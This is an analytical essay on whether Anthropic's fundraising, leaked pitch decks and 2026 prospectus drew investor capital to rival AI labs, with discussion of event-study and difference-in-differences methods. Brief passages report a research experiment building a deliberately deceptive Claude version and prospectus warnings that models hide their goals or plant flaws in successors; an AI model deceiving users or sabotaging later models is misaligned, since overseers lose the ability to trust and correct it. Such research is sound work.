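| What to remove | What stays | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The rhetoric | The rounds, their published prices and Claude | Did forecasts such as the one in the 2023 deck move money? |
| The publicity of the valuation | The rounds, the cash and Claude | Did knowing Anthropic's price change what investors would put into a rival? |
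| The commercial results | Anthropic as a research company with few customers | How much did rivals gain from proof that customers would pay? |
| Anthropic itself | OpenAI and the other labs | Did founding Anthropic raise or lower its rivals' funding overall? |

Only the effects of Anthropic's rhetoric and publicity count as signalling. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI might have kept Anthropic's founders, won some of its customers and had one fewer competitor for capital. Anthropic's publicity could therefore have helped OpenAI raise money even if Anthropic's existence reduced the total. For example, someone could consistently believe that OpenAI would have raised $115 billion instead of $122 billion if Anthropic had kept its valuations secret, but $130 billion if nobody had founded Anthropic. (The $115 billion and $130 billion figures are invented.)

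The separate effects of the slides and the published price also may not add up to their combined effect. If either alone would have persuaded an investor, removing just one changes nothing, and an analyst who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

The effect of one lab's choice can similarly differ from the effect of the whole industry's. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) distinguishes the "switching effect" of changing one participant's treatment while everyone else's stays the same from the "total effect" of a whole programme. Anthropic's managers need to know the switching effect when deciding whether to publish a valuation, given that OpenAI publishes its own. That effect could be tiny even if investors would put much less money into AI in a world where no lab published its valuation.

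A lab with no safety mission that raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation on the same revenue would have given OpenAI's investors the same revenue multiple to work from. Anthropic's safety mission matters here only if it changes how investors respond. They might find a forecast of very powerful AI more believable when it comes from people who also fear the technology, or they might take the warnings as a sign of future regulation and hold back. The moral complaint against Anthropic, that it warned about its competitors and then helped to fund them, does not depend on investors responding differently.

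### Surprise dates

If investors learned about a lab's funding round at a time unrelated to market conditions, a change in rivals' funding right afterwards would be fairly good evidence that the news caused it. A lab's own announcements rarely meet that condition, because labs prefer to raise money when it is plentiful.

Event studies of listed companies estimate abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that the wider market does not explain. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, show that these estimates go wrong when the timing of events follows market conditions, when markets are volatile and when the study covers months instead of days. For example, an earlier study found that companies benefited greatly from political connections to a new US Treasury Secretary, announced during the 2008 crisis, when shares moved more than 6% on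 several of the relevant days. The benefit disappeared when Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu compared the companies with a portfolio of other shares that had tracked them beforehand. By contrast, the choice of model hardly affected short-run estimates of what happens when a company joins the S&P 500, because there are many such events and their dates look random.

The timing of a leak is closer to random, since Anthropic presumably did not choose the day TechCrunch published its 2023 slides. But reporters look for pitch decks when AI is in fashion, and the investors who mattered most may have already seen the slides. Private rivals also take weeks or months to negotiate a funding round, so their funding cannot respond within a day, and much other news arrives before it does.

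Over long periods, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu prefer natural comparisons to models, and they use close merger contests as an example. The losing bidder's later performance shows roughly how the winner would have fared without the deal. Anthropic's oversubscribed rounds might allow a similar comparison. If two similar funds asked for shares and only one got them, comparing their later investments in OpenAI would help show whether missing out on Anthropic sends money to rivals. The funds and the banks would have to release their records to make this possible.

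### Close rivals against other AI companies

Difference-in-differences takes the change in the average for a group that an event should affect and subtracts the change in the average for a group that it should not (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*). The following invented example uses the average amount raised per company in the six months before and the six months after an Anthropic round.

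| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals | $20 billion | $32 billion | $12 billion |
| Other AI companies | $10 billion | $16 billion | $6 billion |

The estimated effect is 12 − 6 = $6 billion for each close rival. This estimate relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without the round both groups would have gained the same dollar amount. But both groups grew by 60%, so if enthusiasm raises everyone's funding by the same percentage, the close rivals would have reached $32 billion anyway and the effect is zero. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) examines this problem in general. The problem is acute for AI labs because their rounds differ so much in size. Percentages are probably the better choice here, since enthusiasm that adds $6 billion to a small company's round is unlikely to add only $6 billion to OpenAI's.

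The method also assumes that no investor reacted before the listing. Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June 2026 but did not list until 19 November. A fund that bought into OpenAI in August because it expected a successful listing would raise the "before" figure and hide part of the effect. A fund that held back cash in August to buy Anthropic's shares would lower that figure and exaggerate the effect.

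Analysts usually check whether the two groups were moving in parallel before the event. Roth and colleagues point out that such tests often miss real differences, but groups in AI data may fail them anyway. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) treated ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as an event and tried four designs with annual data. Three failed the check, and the fourth, on employment growth, passed but found no effect. It also reports that mega-deals made up about 73% of global AI investment by value, so an average for "other AI companies" can depend on whether one large deal closed in June or July.

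Another weakness of the comparison group is that Anthropic's round may affect it too. If $2 billion of the other companies' $6 billion increase came from investors whom Anthropic had inspired, those companies would have gained only $4 billion without the round. Under the dollar version of parallel trends, the true effect on close rivals would then be $8 billion, and the estimate of $6 billion would be too low. If the round instead took $3 billion from the other companies, they would have gained $9 billion without it, and the true effect would be only $3 billion. Butts shows that spillover into the comparison group biases the estimate in the direction opposite to the spillover.

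### Similar companies and quiet dates

Sorting companies by how closely they resemble Anthropic is one way to limit that problem. Butts uses rings of geographic distance around the places that a policy covers, and notes that the same framework works for "economic distance". The inner ring would be labs that train the most capable models, the next would be companies that build products on those models, and the outermost would be AI companies with little connection to either. If investors use Anthropic to value similar companies, the effect should shrink with each ring outward.

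The same pattern would also appear if general enthusiasm were strongest for companies like Anthropic. A successful chatbot, for example, makes OpenAI more attractive than it makes a maker of warehouse robots. Crowding out would even produce the reverse pattern, because it should hit hardest among labs that approach the same funds as Anthropic. An analyst therefore has to define the rings, and decide what each mechanism predicts for them, before looking at the funding figures. Manski's 1991 working paper *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* showed that a researcher who does not know in advance whom people compare themselves with cannot work it out from their behaviour, and that several incompatible groupings may fit the same data.

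The distance of the comparison group also creates a trade-off. Butts describes two studies of federal Empowerment Zones, poor American neighbourhoods that offered incentives to businesses. One compared the zones with mostly distant places that had applied unsuccessfully to become zones, and found large falls in poverty. The other compared them with places within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect, possibly because the neighbours had benefited too. OpenAI is the company most comparable to Anthropic, but it is also the one Anthropic's fundraising is most likely to have affected. A less similar company is unaffected but responds to different news.

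Another check is to repeat the calculation for placebo dates, on which Anthropic announced nothing. If rivals' funding rises as much after those dates, the rise after Anthropic's round is weak evidence that the round caused it. If the round had no effect and the dates were otherwise interchangeable, the real date would show a larger rise than all 19 placebo dates one time in 20 by chance. But the dates are not interchangeable, because AI funding was vastly larger in 2026 than in 2021, so later dates will usually show larger rises. Placebo dates are also scarce, because Anthropic never went six months between September 2025 and November 2026 without announcing a round or listing its shares.

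### Rounds by labs without a safety mission

To find out what the safety mission adds, an analyst could compare Anthropic's rounds with equally surprising rounds by labs that have no such mission. If both kinds drew the same extra capital to rivals, the mission would have added nothing. Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong, are much smaller than Anthropic and draw on different investors, so any difference in the response could have many causes. OpenAI's rounds are closer in size, but people dispute whether OpenAI is a safety-focused lab. The rivals that might benefit from OpenAI's rounds also include Anthropic, which changes the group under study.

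### Investors' memos and rivals' decks

Manski's working paper lists three sources of evidence on whether people influence each other: controlled experiments, people's own statements about why they act, and records of what they do. Funding totals are records of what people do. An investor's internal memo could be more informative, because it might give Anthropic's price as the reason for paying more for OpenAI. A rival's pitch deck that used Anthropic's valuation to justify its own would show that the rival thought the comparison would persuade investors.

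A fund may cite Anthropic's multiple in such a document to justify a decision it has already made, and the documents that reach reporters are probably the striking ones. The best evidence would be two drafts, one from before the Anthropic news and one from after, that differed only in the sum on offer. Peterson cautions that later disclosures do not establish what investors knew when they agreed on a price, and the same is true of recollections.

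An experiment would cost less than one might expect. A researcher could describe a fictional lab to a few hundred professional investors, show a random half of them a high valuation for its competitor, and ask how much each would invest. General enthusiasm for AI should be similar in both groups, so it would not explain a difference in their answers. The experiment would still measure only what investors say they would do, with none of their money at stake. Researchers studying other industries have sometimes found real events that come close to random assignment.

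### Few events, and few companies untouched by them

Anthropic has had eight lettered rounds and one listing, and only a handful of labs compete with it directly. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data with no true effect and 100 comparison units, then applied a standard test that should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. It did so 84% of the time with one affected unit and 15% of the time with five. A single affected unit fits its own average perfectly, so the test treats that unit as if it had no random variation. Other methods estimate the variation from unaffected units or earlier periods. Here, that would mean assuming that OpenAI's funding is about as erratic as a smaller company's, or as it was years ago, and neither assumption is plausible.

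Adding rivals to the analysis helps less than one might expect, because the same news about chips or interest rates affects both OpenAI and SSI. Together they provide less information than two unrelated companies would. Alvarez and Ferman (2020), in *Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Units and Spatial Correlation*, show that some methods that work for a single affected unit can fail when there are several with correlated errors. They propose alternatives, which also rest on assumptions.

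Spillover is harder to correct because it comes from the market itself, not from the choice of sample. *Spillover effects in empirical corporate finance* (Berg, Reisinger and Streitz, 2021) finds that it biases estimates even when the affected companies are chosen at random, and that fixed effects, a common way to remove differences between groups, can make the bias worse. *Three's a crowd* (2026) finds that spillovers also cause problems for designs that subtract a third comparison. If Anthropic's fundraising changed how investors see AI as a whole, it in some sense affected every AI company, and comparing AI companies can show only which ones gained more.

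### A checklist

Anyone presented with evidence that Anthropic's fundraising did or did not draw capital to its rivals can ask:

- Would the rival have lacked Anthropic's slides, its published price, its sales figures or its existence in the imagined alternative?
- When did the rival's investors commit their money, and when could they first have heard about Anthropic's round?
- What else could have made both labs attractive in those weeks, including Anthropic's own revenue?
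- Does the result hold in percentages as well as dollars?
- Could the comparison companies have gained or lost money because of the round, and which way would that push the answer?
- How many separate events lie behind the result, and does it survive without the largest deal?
- What finding would have counted against the claim, and did anyone look for it?

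## What leaked decks and filings told investors

Anthropic's documents are a good record of what it wanted investors to believe, and their dates show when investors could first have acted on them, but they can't show that anyone then invested in OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic told a small group of investors that the leading labs would soon be out of reach, but by October 2026 it was warning the public that the differences between the best AI models might shrink.

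| Document | Author | How outsiders came to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch deck for Series C, spring 2023 | Anthropic | TechCrunch obtained it |
| Revenue forecasts, 2025 | Anthropic | Journalists reported the figures in September and December |
| Notice of a confidential draft filing, 1 June 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic published it |
| Essay on AI that improves itself, 4 June 2026 | Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic | Anthropic published it |
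| Essay on slowing down, September 2026 | Dario Amodei | He published it on his personal blog |
| Draft prospectus, September 2026 | Anthropic | Investors had copies, and Reuters and other outlets saw it |
| Prospectus, 26 October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic filed it publicly with the securities regulator |

### The 2023 pitch deck

In its Series C deck, Anthropic proposed to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the time. This would require spending $1 billion over 18 months, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. Anthropic also hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. The $300 million it sought would have covered less than a third of the model's cost, so investors in the round could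 see that Anthropic would soon seek more money.

AIwire gives the planned computation as 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, could do 1.1 × 10¹⁸ of them per second at full speed, so it would have needed about 105 days. Anthropic expected to use tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Investors in any lab could use these numbers to estimate the cost of keeping up, and a lab with $50 million in the bank would have looked like a weaker investment as a result.

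Anthropic wrote that its models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that whoever trained the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

Readers of the leak argued over whether "anyone" in the deck included OpenAI. Some had understood that Anthropic planned never to get meaningfully ahead of other labs, and thought the deck contradicted this. Others replied that a lab could stay well ahead of new entrants such as Mistral while staying level with OpenAI or slightly behind it. Critics of this reading thought that was a strange thing to tell investors when asking for so much money.

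The wording gives the narrower reading some support. Anthropic wrote of "companies" that train the best models, and the plural leaves room for more than one winner. But it also promised a model ten times as capable as any then in existence, including OpenAI's, and investors who read that probably expected Anthropic not to remain permanently in second place.

Anthropic publicly argued that it needed to build such models for research. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was making a version of Claude that deliberately deceived its users, to test whether standard training would remove the deception. Because such work requires advanced models, it gives a safety-focused lab a reason to stay near the frontier, but it doesn't explain why everyone else would need to fall behind.

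When the round closed, Anthropic announced that the money would support "helpful, harmless, and honest AI systems". Without the leak, OpenAI's potential backers might have seen only this milder pitch. The leak also made the private pitch available to them, though nobody has shown how many of them read or believed it.

### Revenue forecasts from 2025

Later leaks were more about sales. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, reported that Anthropic expected its revenue run rate to rise from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $9 billion by the end. OpenAI had started the year at $5.5 billion, and outsiders expected it to finish at $15 billion to $20 billion. Those figures would take Anthropic's run rate from less than a fifth of OpenAI's to roughly half. OpenAI's investors could see this as proof that customers wanted AI or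 as a sign that they were moving to a competitor.

That forecast seems to have been about right. A company whose run rate climbed from $1 billion to $9 billion over the year would take in $5 billion if the run rate rose by the same amount every month, and $3.6 billion if it rose by the same percentage. Anthropic's actual 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

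The next forecast was far too low. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (December 2025) reported that Anthropic expected a run rate of about $26 billion in 2026 and a profit by 2028. The run rate passed $47 billion in May 2026 and reached about $81 billion in October. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $1.6 billion in adjusted operating income, which leaves out some costs, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). With those costs included, it had an operating loss of $693 million.

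Investors who remembered the December forecast had good reason to take Anthropic's next one more seriously. Their opinion of its rivals may also have improved, but most of that change would count as general enthusiasm because it came from customer spending.

Amodei explained the sales to Fortune by saying that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same thing (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). An investor who agreed would see safety work as a way to win customers, and one that rivals could copy.

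### Warnings in the months before the listing

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing without giving a price or number of shares. Three days later, Favaro and Clark wrote in their essay that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors.

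Fortune (2026) described the essay as urging an industry-wide pause. The Miami Herald quoted a milder request, that the world keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". But for an investor, an eightfold increase in code is about as encouraging as anything in the 2023 deck, even in an essay about danger. It is also encouraging about OpenAI, which can use its own models to write code.

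In a September essay, Amodei wrote that AI developers "must slow the pace" of improvement in their models, but that progress would still seem fast. He also presented Anthropic's record as proof that a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, note that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay.

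Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, so his essay gave investors no obvious reason to move money from Anthropic to OpenAI. If every lab slowed down together, none would gain on the others, and all of them might need less money for a while. OpenAI would become more attractive to investors, and could win some of Anthropic's customers, if Anthropic slowed down alone. Readers who doubted that the other labs would agree to slow down might have expected the race to continue as before.

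By the end of September, investors were also passing around the draft prospectus. Reporters described its main contents four weeks before Anthropic first filed a prospectus publicly on 26 October, so a study that uses the filing date as the day investors learned of them would start too late. Investors received some financial details separately at an event in October. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some current and prospective investors then valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. If investors also used the lower figure as a reference point for OpenAI, the extra information would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money at a high valuation.

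### Competition in the prospectus

In its public prospectus, Anthropic made larger claims about AI than it had in 2023, but claimed less of an advantage for the leading AI companies. It predicted that AI would change the economy more than industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet had. It also cited the research firm IDC's estimate that AI's economic impact would total $22.5 trillion through 2031, and suggested this was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

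But Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic also warned that the most advanced models might become harder to tell apart. The company added that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter. The article also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months. It notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the lead for long.

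This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 forecast that nobody would be able to catch up. The forecast was about the cycles after 2025/26, so it could still come true, but the leaders had not pulled away by the time Anthropic sold shares to the public. Legal caution may explain part of the change in tone, because buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus.

If investors believed both the deck and the prospectus, the backers of a lab in third or fourth place may have had more reason to keep funding it in 2026 than in 2023. In Tullock's contest, a follower spends most when the prize is large and the leader has no head start. The deck described a large prize and a decisive head start, while the prospectus described a larger prize and a lead that Anthropic might lose.

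The idea of a decisive lead partly survived. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a blogger who follows the AI companies, finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An investor could conclude that success depends on being first to close the loop. That would be a reason to buy shares in several labs that might be first, and to avoid those that can't afford to try.

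The prospectus also showed that Anthropic pays its competitors directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* lists Anthropic's commitments for chips and data centres, including $114.5 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to SpaceX.AI, a SpaceX subsidiary. Both companies train models that compete with Claude. The SpaceX.AI commitment is about as large as OpenAI's $122 billion round.

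These payments are revenue for Google and SpaceX, not investment, and the two companies will have to spend much of the money on supplying the computing. The payments also aren't part of the signalling effect, because Anthropic would owe them regardless of what investors believed. But some of the money investors give Anthropic will reach these rivals through the payments, and totals of what rivals raise from investors don't include it.

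### Self-improvement, catastrophe and slowing down

Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or plant flaws in later models, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company expected such flaws to be hard to find and fix, and conceded that new models might arrive faster than it could evaluate them.

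An amended prospectus added an admission, according to Inc. Russia, that Anthropic had already used AI to develop models whose jumps in ability its staff recognized only after development was over. Anthropic promised to keep people involved in building its models even if full automation became possible. It had not classed any existing model as having crossed its threshold for a sharp acceleration of progress.

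Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. It said that models had become better at hiding their goals and behaviour, so it might become less able to measure whether they were following their intended goals. It also warned that a disaster might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

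The passages on slowing down contained less than Amodei's essay might have led investors to expect. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic gave a commercial reason in the draft prospectus, writing that new models drive revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is "inherent to remaining at the ...". Not all customers would leave if Anthropic released nothing for six months, but many have no long-term contract and could easily switch to OpenAI.

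The draft prospectus gives little indication of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Wang and Soni report that it did not disclose what the company spends on safety research. Anthropic had said earlier in September that safety accounted for about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. It told investors it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI, but conceded that the returns on its safety work were unclear.

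### SpaceX's prospectus for comparison

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 without claiming that it exists to make AI safe. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026), it told investors that its businesses could address a market of $28.5 trillion, of which AI made up 93%. This figure isn't comparable with IDC's $22.5 trillion, which estimates AI's impact on the economy. Still, SpaceX's claim shows that a company doesn't need a safety mission to promise investors a huge market. If such promises drew capital to rivals, SpaceX's probably contributed too.

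The two companies differ more clearly in their warnings. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's filing, or 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They fill about 38 of the 277 pages of SpaceX's, or 14%, by Wang and Soni's count. One AI risk SpaceX described was that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's products, according to The Jerusalem Post.

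Anthropic's founders also presented AI's dangers as a reason for the company to exist. In their letter to shareholders, they wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they founded Anthropic largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* describes the company's case as a paradox in which Anthropic must make AI more powerful to make it safer. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, was more critical, telling CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

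### Whether warnings of danger attract investors

A company that warns its product might end humanity is also telling investors that the product will be extraordinarily powerful, and some critics think this is intentional. Michael Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, has argued that apocalyptic fears distract people from the harm AI already does, as its promoters hope. Inc. Russia suggests that the alarming passages in Anthropic's prospectus may partly serve as marketing, though it adds that Claude's abilities in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity did improve enormously in 2026.

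American law requires companies selling shares to disclose risks. SpaceX, too, directed readers to its risk factors from the cover of its prospectus, and Jay Ritter, an expert on listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic also had a particular reason to include extinction, because Hubinger had publicly put the chance that AI kills humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A commentary in The State of AI, written before the public filing, argued that playing down the danger in the prospectus would leave the company exposed, because one of its own senior safety researchers would be contradicting it.

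Securities rules required the risk section, but they did not require Favaro and Clark to publish their essay three days after the draft filing, or Amodei to publish his while investors were waiting for the listing. Anthropic was already warning about the dangers of large models in 2022, years before it had shares to sell to the public, so it probably did not invent the warnings for the listing. But it was also using them that year to explain why it needed money.

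Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in its prospectus, treated the problem of controlling AI as a fairly ordinary one and played down how much it would give up for safety. If Anthropic thought that fear sold shares, one would expect it to stress extinction most there. Nolan, by contrast, called the risk factors perhaps the wildest ever from a company trying to go public. The two judgements are compatible, because Nolan was comparing Anthropic with other companies and Mowshowitz was writing for readers who already knew what Anthropic says elsewhere. Together they suggest that Anthropic disclosed far more danger than companies normally do but did not stress that danger as much as it could have.

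The warnings may also have put some buyers off. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raise doubts about whether AI companies can keep growing, and that small investors had every reason to question that growth. The heavy demand for Anthropic's shares doesn't prove him wrong, since buyers may have wanted the revenue growth despite the danger.

Whatever Anthropic's motives, its warnings were mostly about advanced AI in general, so they would make OpenAI's models seem as powerful or frightening as its own. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident involving "any frontier AI" could bring public anger and strict regulation on the whole industry, even if its own models hadn't caused it.

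## Rivals' funding rounds before and after Anthropic's

AI companies raised $495.5 billion of venture funding in the first nine months of 2026, 2.8 times as much as in the same months of 2025. OpenAI raised $132 billion of this and Anthropic $95 billion, according to CB Insights figures in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). In all of 2024, then a record year, AI companies raised $108 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Funding On Track To Double 2024's Record Total Of $108B* (2025). With totals growing this fast, nearly every well-known lab raised more after one of Anthropic's rounds than before it, whether or not that round contributed to the increase.

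### How much of the money a signal could move

Data companies count venture funding differently. For all industries over the nine months, CB Insights counted $698.3 billion, Crunchbase $679 billion (The National Law Review's *Q3 2026*), and KPMG $728.3 billion (Newmoney's *KPMG*). For the third quarter alone, the highest count is 18% above the lowest, so a shift of a few billion dollars from one quarter to the next may not reflect a real change.

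Big technology companies spend even more on AI than venture investors do. At the start of 2026, *The biggest startups raised a record amount in 2025, dominated by AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cited a projection of more than $500 billion in AI infrastructure spending that year. After first-quarter results, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put those four companies' planned capital spending alone at about $725 billion. They fund most of this from their own earnings and borrowing, and they don't rely on Anthropic's investors to judge what AI is worth. Their spending overlaps with venture investment, because the labs spend much of what they raise on computing that these companies build.

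Some infrastructure money depends on outside investors' opinion of a lab. Oracle sold $30 billion of new shares and $10 billion of notes in 2026 to pay for data centres, then announced that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded. Within days its shares closed at $101.17, almost 13% below the $116 that buyers of the last batch had paid, according to ABC Money's *Oracle says OpenAI deal is fully funded after final capital raise* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. If Anthropic's fundraising made investors keener on Oracle's shares, OpenAI would benefit by getting its data centres, but the benefit would not appear in its own funding total.

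A rough ceiling for the signalling effect on private funding is about $315 billion. This is the $495.5 billion minus Anthropic's own $95 billion, the $80 billion that Amazon and Nvidia committed to OpenAI in February, and the $5 billion that Nvidia reportedly put into SSI. Amazon committed $50 billion of the OpenAI money and Nvidia $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Both companies sell computing or chips to the labs, and Amazon has owned part of Anthropic since 2023, so neither had much to learn from a published valuation.

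That figure includes robot makers and data-centre operators as well as labs, and much of the money would surely have come without Anthropic's fundraising. If Anthropic's fundraising had increased the total by 5%, all other AI companies together would have gained $15 billion over nine months. That is a lot for a lab like Mistral, but only about 2% of what the four technology companies planned to spend in the year.

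### The order of events in 2022 and 2023

The complaint against Anthropic began with the deck that TechCrunch published in April 2023, in the middle of a busy year for AI investors.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Inflection, a new chatbot company, raises $225 million |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion |
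| 9 March 2023 | Elon Musk registers xAI as a company |
| 6 April 2023 | TechCrunch publishes details of Anthropic's deck |
| 23 May 2023 | Anthropic announces its $450 million Series C |
| 24 May 2023 | Nvidia forecasts $11 billion of sales for the next quarter, over 50% more than analysts expected |
| 13 June 2023 | Mistral, a Paris lab a few weeks old, raises €105 million |
| 29 June 2023 | Inflection raises $1.3 billion, with Microsoft and Nvidia among the investors |
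| 12 July 2023 | Musk announces xAI to the public |
| December 2023 | Mistral raises €385 million, and xAI seeks up to $1 billion |

The AI boom began before Anthropic's pitch deck leaked. By then, ChatGPT had been available for four months, Microsoft had made its investment and Musk had registered xAI. Mint credits ChatGPT with setting off the boom and notes how quickly imitators followed. Some investors saw Anthropic's slides before the leak, but a private pitch for $300 million probably didn't prompt Microsoft to invest, since it had backed OpenAI since 2019.

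Investors' behavior in those months also fits this account. Singh reports that Spark Capital led Anthropic's Series C at the urging of one partner, Yasmin Razavi, while several other venture firms were more focused on OpenAI. Those firms were already looking at Anthropic's main rival and didn't need Anthropic's forecast to draw their attention to it.

An effect on Mistral and Inflection is more plausible, because they raised money two to three months after the leak. But Nvidia's forecast also came before both rounds and drew wide attention in the industry. Inflection had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars before ChatGPT came out, and two of its new investors sold it computing power or chips.

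Mistral's backers had to reject part of Anthropic's argument. Investors who believed both Anthropic's cost estimate and its forecast about the leaders would have seen little point in giving €105 million to a company with no model. In its own memo to investors, which also leaked, Mistral argued that most of the value in generative AI would lie in the models themselves, that an American oligopoly was forming and that Europe had no serious contender. Like Anthropic in its deck, Mistral told investors to act before a few firms took the market, but it used that urgency as a reason to fund a new company. The two labs' similar claims, made within months of each other, may have reinforced each other, or both labs may have been describing what ChatGPT had made obvious.

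### Who moved first in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were similar in size and raised money within weeks of each other. The table compares their valuations.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Reportedly closes $10–15 billion at about $350 billion | Reportedly in talks to raise up to $100 billion at about $830 billion |
| February | Announces Series G, $30 billion at $380 billion | Raises $110 billion at $730 billion before the new money |
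| 31 March | | Closes the round at $122 billion, worth $852 billion with the new money |
| 28 May | Announces Series H at $965 billion | |
| Late September to early October | Buyers discuss a listing at up to $2 trillion | Seeks at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion |
| 6 November | Buyers discuss $1.2–1.5 trillion | Receives $11 billion at $1.25 trillion |
| 19 November | Lists at about $1.5 trillion | |
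| 1 December | Trades at about $1.4 trillion | Still looking for the rest of up to $20 billion |

Anthropic announced its winter round, Series G, first, but the two labs had negotiated at the same time. City AM's *Anthropic and OpenAI raise billions as LLM race accelerates* reported both sets of talks and gave a valuation of $830 billion for OpenAI. If that figure included the full $100 billion of new money, investors were already discussing the $730 billion pre-money valuation they agreed to at the end of February. Anthropic's announcement therefore seems to have had no effect on OpenAI's valuation.

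Anthropic's round could have affected how much OpenAI raised. OpenAI's round grew from a possible $100 billion to $110 billion in February and $122 billion at the end of March, by which time it included about $3 billion from individual investors who bought through banks, according to The Rio Times. It is unlikely that all of this $22 billion increase was a response to Anthropic. OpenAI's backers might also have reacted to earlier reports of Anthropic's $350 billion valuation, and Anthropic's backers to reports of OpenAI's. xAI was also filling a $20 billion round in February, with $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain. Since three labs were raising record sums in the same weeks, general investor enthusiasm is an obvious possible explanation.

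Series H is the clearest case of Anthropic moving first. It valued Anthropic above OpenAI in May, and four months later OpenAI was seeking a valuation that would put it back on top, as The Business Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in new funding at US$1.4 trillion value* pointed out. OpenAI's own growth is enough to explain the increase, even if it wasn't responding to Anthropic's higher valuation. The price it wanted was 64% above its March valuation, while its revenue had roughly doubled. Investors paid 35.5 times revenue in March, which implies a run rate of about $24 billion, and by October OpenAI was telling investors that the run rate had reached $50 billion.

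OpenAI was asking for a valuation over a third higher than the $1.03 trillion implied by Anthropic's Series H multiple, so it did not simply copy that multiple. Its listing had been postponed, so it also needed what people familiar with the talks called a bridge, meaning money to last until it could sell shares to the public.

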